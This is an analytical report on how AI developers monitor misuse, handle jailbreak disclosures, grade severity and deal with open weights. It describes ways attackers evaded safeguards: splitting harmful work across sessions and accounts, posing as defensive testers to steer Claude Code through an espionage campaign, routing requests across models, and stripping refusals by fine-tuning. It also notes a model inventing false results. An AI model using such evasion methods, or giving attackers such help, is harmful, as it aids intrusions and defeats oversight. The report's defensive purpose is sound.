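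Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government bring in an outside party for the most sensitive tier, but they give one government influence over which foreign power companies and banks get the best defensive tools. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like this one. If such a body could also hear appeals and publish its reasons for refusing applicants, it would answer the objection better than a company's assurance that it chooses fairly.

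## How monitoring catches what guardrails miss

Identity checks can't keep out every malicious user, so developers also have to watch how people use a model. A guardrail must allow or block a request within moments, but monitoring can use an account's whole history.

The extra evidence from monitoring matters most when someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian attacker who built spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions. Building a login page and writing a Telegram bot are both ordinary programming tasks, but a reviewer with all the sessions can work out that someone is stealing passwords when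 the page imitates an antivirus company's and sends every password to the bot.

### From a log to a ban

Monitoring begins with a log of requests and answers, which the provider stores with the account, time and internet address. The longer the provider keeps this log, the slower the projects it can notice. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, Anthropic's default for Mythos models, it can't compare a request from March with one from June unless it flagged the March request before deleting it.

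Automated tools then flag what looks suspicious. A request can be worth flagging even if a guardrail blocked it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so there was no harmful answer to investigate. But the applicants appeared to be civilians planning to work at a military institute, and Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

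Flags on single messages can miss a harmful task split across many messages, and reviewers don't have time to read months of transcripts. One remedy is to have a model summarise each session in a sentence or two, then check all of an account's summaries together. The summaries should record what the user did separately from what the user claimed. Otherwise a lie such as "this is my own website" will appear in the summary as fact and mislead whoever reads it.

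The provider also has to work out which accounts belong together, since the Iranian attacker used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Shared details can reveal the connection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registration email had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic found that an account used for virus research logged in through proxies, which relay traffic and hide its origin. A banned account farm had used the same proxies. One shared address is weak evidence, because thousands of honest people may use the same proxy. Some linked accounts are also harmless. Of nine that Anthropic connected to a Russian team building attack drones, eight did only ordinary freelance work.

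Human investigators then decide what the flags mean, which can be hard even when they have the whole record. Anthropic's report includes five biology cases, and the company does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Secrecy can be better evidence of intent than the science itself. For example, one researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

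If the investigators conclude that someone is misusing the model, they can ban the accounts and, in serious cases, refer the matter to the authorities, who, unlike the company, can search a laboratory or arrest someone. Investigations can also start with information from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. For example, a tip from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

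### How a weak detector can catch a long project

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that jailbreaks will keep working. Its threat model for biological weapons is a small team that lacks top expertise and needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. The team would have to send hundreds or possibly thousands of queries, and the developer only has to catch one.

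Redwood would remove biology from the main model's training data and offer help with biology through a separate service, which might cost five times as much and require a passport. A group of AI monitors would check requests and answers for signs of bioterrorism and of jailbreaking. Some monitors would get only the request or only the answer, and others a paraphrase or an extract, so that a prompt that fools one is less likely to fool them all. Experts would audit the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1%. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would ban the user permanently and tell the FBI. The developer would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak, which would make it hard for attackers to practise against the monitors.

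Even poor monitors could catch a project that takes many queries. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 50 queries and the monitors flag each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that none is flagged is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance of at least one flag passes one half by the 14th query, so the developer would often have a warning well before the project is complete. The result depends heavily on how many queries the project needs.

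| Queries needed | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Suppose the attacker spreads the 50 queries over ten accounts that the developer can't link. Each account sends five queries and escapes notice 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The chance that at least one account gets flagged is still 92%, because the total number of queries hasn't changed. But the developer will catch only about two of the ten, and the others can carry on. If the developer can link the accounts, the first flag exposes the whole project. Russian-speaking malware developers have worked this way, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. They opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, made one small improvement to their code in each, and then abandoned the account.

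As with layered guardrails, this arithmetic fails if the misses aren't independent. Suppose half of all attackers have a disguise that the monitors never catch, while the monitors flag 10% of the other attackers' malicious queries. The average detection rate is still 5%, but just over half of the 50-query projects now escape. To test whether its varied monitors prevent this, Redwood proposes having teams of biologists and language-model experts try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries past the system. The system would pass only if it was very likely to catch the teams. This tests the plan better than timing a single jailbreak, because the plan allows single jailbreaks to succeed.

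If enough people try, one may still escape detection. If each attacker makes 100 queries and each query has a 5% chance of being flagged, any one attacker escapes only 0.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 200 attackers escapes is about 70%. Redwood proposes treating detected attempts as a warning. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts that used the model, the developer would have to shut down the biology service or spend much more on review.

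Cases from 2026 give mixed support to the plan's main assumption, that serious projects need many queries. One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals did send Claude many queries, but Anthropic banned the researcher only after they had exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers had kept this work on its weakest models, which had less stringent safeguards. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A grant application is far from a weapon, but a more capable model can evidently provide more help in fewer exchanges, so the plan will become less reliable as models improve.

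For cybercrime, Redwood expected the danger to come from cheaper labour across many crimes, and thought a developer might keep damage below $100 million just by limiting criminal queries to about 100,000. That estimate dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. AI agents can now carry out much of a break-in themselves, so a developer should not assume that 100,000 criminal queries would still cause less than $100 million in damage.

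### Why most flags are false alarms

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In another invented example, one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector flags 99% of malicious conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its roughly 5,100 flags are correct. At five minutes per flagged conversation, reviewers would need about 425 hours to find the 99 malicious ones.

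A developer who banned everyone the detector flagged would ban about fifty honest users for every attacker. Developers should use flags to choose whose activity to examine more closely. Redwood keeps the number of flags manageable by first setting how many queries it has the capacity to review, such as the most suspicious 0.1%, and accepting whatever detection rate results.

Counting flags over time also helps. Suppose the monitors flag 5% of an attacker's queries and 0.1% of an honest user's, and each sends 50. If one flag is enough to start a review, the developer reviews 92% of attackers and 4.9% of honest users. If it takes two, the figures fall to 72% and 0.12%. The developer then catches about a fifth fewer attackers but reviews only about one-fortieth as many honest users. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain users, such as a vaccine researcher who may trigger the monitors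 every day, so reviewers need to know about the user's work as well as the number of flags.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The clearest public example of monitoring catching a guardrail bypass is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

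The group's operators got past Claude's training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scanning to attack and the final choice of which data to steal.

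Eventually the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic does not describe the trigger further, but the traffic was unusual. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. An attacker who wants the speed of an AI agent has to produce traffic like this, although legitimate security firms also run automated tests.

By then the campaign was well advanced. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which Claude had collected passwords, searched internal databases and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and banning the group from Claude could not take that access away.

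Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Ten days is reasonable for an investigation of this size, but the attacks were much faster. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes.

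The campaign therefore only partly supports the idea that guardrails can hold until someone catches the attacker. Anthropic confirmed breaches at few of the targets, but monitoring was not the only reason. Claude also hampered the attackers by exaggerating and sometimes inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work.

### What the newest threat reports add

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows that less well-resourced attackers have adopted similar methods.

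| Attackers | Reported scale | Notable method |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | AI agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Agents searched for software flaws around the clock |
| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | A month of attacks on stolen API keys |
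| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software company | Used a victim's API key for about three weeks |

In a larger study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

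Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Its newest reports are about propaganda and add little about hacking or weapons. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian operation and one Iranian operation.

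Google published at least four reports on attackers' use of AI in 2026. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that threat activity by AI agents has crossed "a significant threshold". An accompanying post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift to autonomous attacks and promotes Google's own defensive product. Google has an advantage over a company that monitors only its own model, because its incident response business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins for the victims and can find attacks that used someone else's model. Google says the May edition also draws on Mandiant's work.

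None of these figures shows what share of misuse the companies catch. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more attackers. Anthropic reports that it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one attempt to copy their capabilities. Stronger safeguards may partly explain this. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. But the public had access to Fable for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

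### Where monitoring falls short

Some attacks finish before anyone reads the log. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Redwood suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for human review, which would help against such attacks. A pause should require several flags, or it would mostly interrupt honest customers. Redwood also acknowledges that its whole plan would be much weaker if one to thirty queries were enough to be dangerous, but it doubts they would be.

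Banned users often come back. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which was copying Claude's capabilities, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI reports the return of a probable Russian influence operation. A ban still creates work for the attacker, who needs a new identity and must avoid anything that links the new account to the old one. Developers should treat a ban as a delay of uncertain length.

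Attackers can also use another company's model for the revealing part of a job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The platform for life scientists used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developers wrote a software test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. If the sorting works perfectly, Anthropic's logs will contain only the harmless part of the research.

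An account's activity may come from more than one person. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys rotated among them, so that the attacks blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Monitoring has to detect the change in a familiar customer's behavior, and closing the account would punish the victim of the theft. Resellers cause the opposite problem, because many customers share one account. The account that produced the poxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Treating such an account as one user would mix their activity together and misrepresent what each customer was doing.

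Some customers use services with zero data retention, which don't store their conversations. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't review it later. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude this way after the bans. Anthropic learned more from the platform's developers, who had also used Claude through accounts outside the service and had written about customers who disliked being blocked. Anthropic now argues that providers can't offer frontier biology safely without some data retention. This is persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities, but it would be a poor reason to retain routine data such as hospitals' billing queries.

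Retaining and reviewing conversations reduces users' privacy. Redwood thinks developers should set the expectation that queries to powerful models aren't private, much like emails to a contractor. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and in the invented example above, 98% of the conversations that reviewers read are innocent. Some of the people affected never chose the company that monitors them. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had been secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, including working passwords and internal company code. Developers can reduce the intrusion by using automated checks first, removing names before a person reads anything, and reserving full human review for accounts with repeated flags in the most dangerous fields.

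### What companies tell each other

Because attackers move between providers, one company's discovery can help the others. Much of the sharing in these reports is about individual cases. Anthropic gave its findings about the life scientists' platform to the other affected AI companies and to government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the platform's traffic. It also told other developers how a chain of fake dating apps was using their models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted the same attacker Anthropic had recently flagged. Anthropic also publishes technical traces, such as web domains and internet addresses, that any company can look for in its own logs.

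Sharing confirmed cases helps a second company find an attacker whom the first has already identified. It does much less about someone who splits a job between two companies' models, giving the harmless part to one and the malicious part to the other, because each company may have too little evidence to open a case. To catch that person, companies would have to share suspicions before confirming them, and most of those suspicions would be wrong. A researcher whom one provider flagged by mistake could then lose access to all of them. It would be safer to share technical traces early, treat a match only as a reason to investigate, and require each company to find its own evidence before banning anyone.

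## What to do when a bypass is discovered

Developers learn about bypasses through monitoring, which can find people already misusing a model, and from researchers, who often report a technique before any sign of harmful use. The developer then has to decide how dangerous the technique is and how far to restrict the model while working on a fix. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about both, and everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

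### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

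Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico story cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

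The government feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards and use the capabilities behind them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The report also came from what the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner". If officials could not tell whether the technique unlocked one minor behaviour or the whole model, they had some reason not to wait.

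Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential, narrow jailbreak. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a fair objection to a rule that treats any jailbreak as grounds for a recall. CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card had disclosed a more impressive jailbreak, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer tasks by AI agents within days.

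In its tests, Anthropic also found that less capable models could do the same work, and that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code. This is good evidence that the help described in the report gave attackers little uplift, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done against a harder target, because Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

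Anthropic had shown the findings to Katie Moussouris, the security researcher who had described the model as working as intended. Moussouris went further and wrote that they were "not a jailbreak" but "Defense Oriented Prompting", which drew out capabilities that defenders need. The claim that this was not a jailbreak is doubtful, since by Moussouris's own account Fable refused one request and then accepted a reworded one. But the block may have been too broad. Anthropic called the blocked behaviour routine defensive work. In September it began letting users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which is much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

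The exploit code is harder to judge, because "demonstrating" an exploit can mean different things. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how well models perform dual-use hacking tasks, grades code by what it enables. Some code only shows that a bug exists, perhaps by crashing a program, and an attacker would need major new research to use it. More dangerous code already gives access to something like a company's internal network, and an attacker only has to adapt it or combine it with other steps. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which kind of code was in Amazon's report.

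Anthropic and the government spent two weeks reviewing the evidence and training a new classifier. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives.

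It's unclear how much this improved safety. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a user may get equivalent help unless Opus 4.8 refuses. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions.

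The suspension also harmed security. It took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair important software, even though the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Ma cites Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned on X that AI companies might now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. If that happens, officials will learn about the next serious jailbreak later.

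### Grading severity

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. Capability gain measures how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's work or significantly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the output is unreliable and only an expert could pick out the good parts. Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

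The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponisation measures how little work and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero.

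The draft adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding them makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, as the exponential levels suggest. But a simple sum would give points to a useless jailbreak just for being public and easy to use, so a separate rule rates any jailbreak with no capability gain as CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples, which show the extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A prompt that produces a harmless example of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain the example.

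Reviewers may raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This rule prevents a company from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to ignore it. It protects less against a company that scores the individual axes too low, especially capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would apparently get that zero. Outsiders should therefore be able to repeat the comparison with other models.

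Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the model doesn't change. In the draft's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 now rates CJS-0.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it could reward companies for having careless competitors. The draft counts other AI models among the tools already available. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search would cost about $58. If a jailbroken Grok can do a task, another developer might argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. Companies should agree on whether a model that helps only when jailbroken counts as "available".

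CNAS proposed a different set of axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, counted in cyber targets and tasks | Universality, from one prompt to several domains |
| How easily can others obtain and use it? | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation, scored separately | Diffusion |
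| How long a task does it work for? | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long work by an agent |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer might produce a piece of malware, while one that holds for hours could let an agent carry out much of a break-in, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic also usefully separates discoverability from ease of weaponisation, since a technique can be hard to find but easy to copy. CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess jailbreaks, whereas developers currently tend to grade jailbreaks of their own models.

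0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses a different scale from Anthropic's. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for scoring a technique from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many companies and models the technique affects, 30% on how well it adapts to different subjects and 30% on how dangerous the output is. A technique that works against every major model therefore scores higher at 0DIN, whereas Anthropic's scale gives less weight to help that other models also give. Both are reasonable, because 0DIN's score reflects how many companies have something to fix and Anthropic's reflects how much one company's failure helps an attacker.

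Security teams have already had trouble with scores like these. Since the mid-2000s they have rated software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS is useful as a common language but a poor guide to what to fix first, because the basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what it would let them reach in a particular organisation. It cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

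Anthropic's four axes have a similar gap. None of them measures whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, although the company gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of what would trigger its fastest response. A developer can often check its own logs for current use, so this should affect the response even if it isn't part of the score.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning a scale that grades their own products. It would prefer a neutral owner, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal, which Ferreira describes as another CVSS-style system, involves more companies, but the Forum is still an industry body.

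### From report to repair

A bypass report should include the exact prompts, the model version, the full answers and the number of failed attempts, so that the developer can repeat the attack. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard form, which would save researchers from guessing what each company wants. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

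The developer should then try to reproduce the result many times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a technique works 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail (0.95¹⁰), and the developer could wrongly dismiss the report. CNAS recommends testing variants of the attack and trying it on models from across the industry. These tests show how general the weakness is, which other companies need a warning, and whether the same help was already available elsewhere.

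Meanwhile, investigators should search stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique, because the researcher who reported it may not have been the first to find it. If someone has already used it to attack a company, fixing the model will not help that company, so the developer has to warn it.

Once the developer has a provisional severity score, it can choose a temporary restriction. CNAS lists increasingly restrictive responses: patching the individual jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off public access. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A developer could, for example, make the classifier stricter for one kind of request and accept the extra false positives for a few days.

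In June, Anthropic could probably have used a weaker model for all requests to look for software flaws while the two sides studied Amazon's report. That would have annoyed many programmers, but it would have left Fable available for everything else. Withdrawing a model entirely is easier to justify when a technique unlocks a wide range of dangerous help and narrower blocks keep failing. A withdrawal should come with a date for review and a statement of what evidence would end it.

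A permanent repair usually means retraining a classifier or the model. The developer then has to test whether the repair works and how many harmless requests it blocks. Ideally, the person who reported the bypass and someone who has not worked on the old version both attack the new one. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its new safeguards after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently.

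The "over 99%" figure for Fable's repair needs the same care. If the failure rate were exactly 1% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a run of blocked requests should attract attention. But the figure measures performance against only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles techniques that Amazon's researchers didn't try.

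Some jailbreaks will have no quick fix. The developer can then keep the restriction in place and help prepare the likely targets. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak lets more people mount cyberattacks, the government should help secure the systems they would probably attack. Securing them takes longer than changing a classifier, but it also protects against people who get the same help from another model.

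### Whether a patch removes more than one attack

A patch may block one prompt, a technique in all its wordings, or a whole kind of help however the user asks for it. Blocking a single prompt is easy and does little harm to other users, but an attacker can often get around it by rewording. FAR.AI found this when it adapted public jailbreaks whose original wording companies had already blocked. Blocking a whole kind of help stops many attacks but also turns away honest users. Anthropic's June classifier targeted the behaviour described in Amazon's report, which probably explains why it interfered with so much ordinary coding.

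Google says repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, saying some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Developers could get more examples from Timm and colleagues' attack software, which could produce millions of prompts to train on. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses found by this kind of search, which needs few resources, are also easy to patch.

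That is persuasive for recombinations of known tricks, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks. It doesn't follow that the same patches will stop new techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has since got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is not a critic attacking its results.)

Automated search also makes it easier to look for a new bypass after each patch. CNAS describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, which gradually improves an attack using only the target system's responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Patching works better when combined with monitoring, because a search like this begins with many refused requests, and a provider that watches for clusters of refusals has a chance to ban the account before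 the search succeeds.

A developer can measure how well a patch generalises by keeping some variants of the attack out of the training data. If the patch blocks 99% of the variants used in training but only 60% of the held-out ones, the classifier has mostly learned to recognise particular examples, and the developer should expect another report soon. If it blocks 95% of the held-out variants, the classifier has probably learned something general about the technique. Even then, someone who invents a different technique may need no more time than before, so developers should also record how many hours fresh testers take to find the next bypass.

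### Bounties, secrecy and excluded reports

Developers pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks because a report costs them much less than an attack. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic sets the amount using an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the jailbreak's answers are. Paying for universal jailbreaks gives people a good reason to look for the broadest failures, but less reason to report a narrow jailbreak, which could still help an expert who lacks only one step.

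Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the restrictions these programmes place on researchers. Those joining the weapons bounties at Anthropic or OpenAI must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been repaired, and OpenAI's terms restrict disclosure of all prompts, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak could help someone seeking a weapon. But once a developer has fixed the problem, a permanent ban on disclosing it mainly protects the developer's reputation.

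Researchers outside the bounties may have nowhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which are designed for complaints about individual answers and give no way to describe a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

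Their claim that researchers have no safe way to report weapons jailbreaks outside the bounties is too broad, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Since the Fable episode, Anthropic has also accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise that programme because anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing, so a skilled tester who needs the income may still choose a more secretive programme or not bother.

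Researchers also worry about getting into trouble, because testing for dangerous answers can violate a company's terms of use. Companies may fear that a record of a reported danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. In a proposal with 34 authors from fields including law and security, Longpre and Appel recommend that developers adopt legal language protecting good-faith research. That protection should apply only if researchers stop once they have shown the problem and do not keep or share weapons information.

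For traditional software, public disclosure helps because thousands of organisations may need to install a repair. But the provider of a hosted model can repair it for everyone at once, so most people have little use for the working prompt, though other AI companies may need it to protect their own models. The public still needs to know how serious the failure was, how long the repair took and whether anyone exploited it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach to research. It reports how eight models performed against jailbreaks in 11 categories of harm, but withholds operational details that would help attackers and provides for controlled independent review.

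Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at the same time and set a deadline for repairs. It would then help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the companies provide, and release figures on how long each company takes to fix its models. The CERT Coordination Center has done much the same work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's existing process.

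A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would be better than leaving each researcher to negotiate with each company, and it would reduce the temptation for companies to play down their own failures. It would also put many unrepaired jailbreaks in one place, which would attract thieves, so it should delete working prompts when it no longer needs them. Repair deadlines are harder to set than they are for ordinary software because a developer may never be able to remove a weakness completely. If a deadline passes without a full repair, the clearinghouse could put pressure on the developer by publishing the severity and the affected models, but withhold the technique so that attackers can't use it.

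## What changes when attackers hold the model itself

A developer can retrain a classifier or restrict a feature for everyone because every request passes through its computers. It loses that control if attackers get the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately. Some developers publish their weights, and others keep them secret but could have them stolen.

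Publishing a model's weights removes most safeguards at once, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Theft has the same effect. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and the developer has no accounts to ban, no logs to monitor and no way to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month. It could publish a safer version, but attackers could keep the old one.

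### Why refusals are easy to remove

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training because that training is part of the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further to comply. This takes little work because fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what the model can already do, according to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

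*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which training on a few harmful examples broke a model's refusals, and others in which training on harmless examples did too. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

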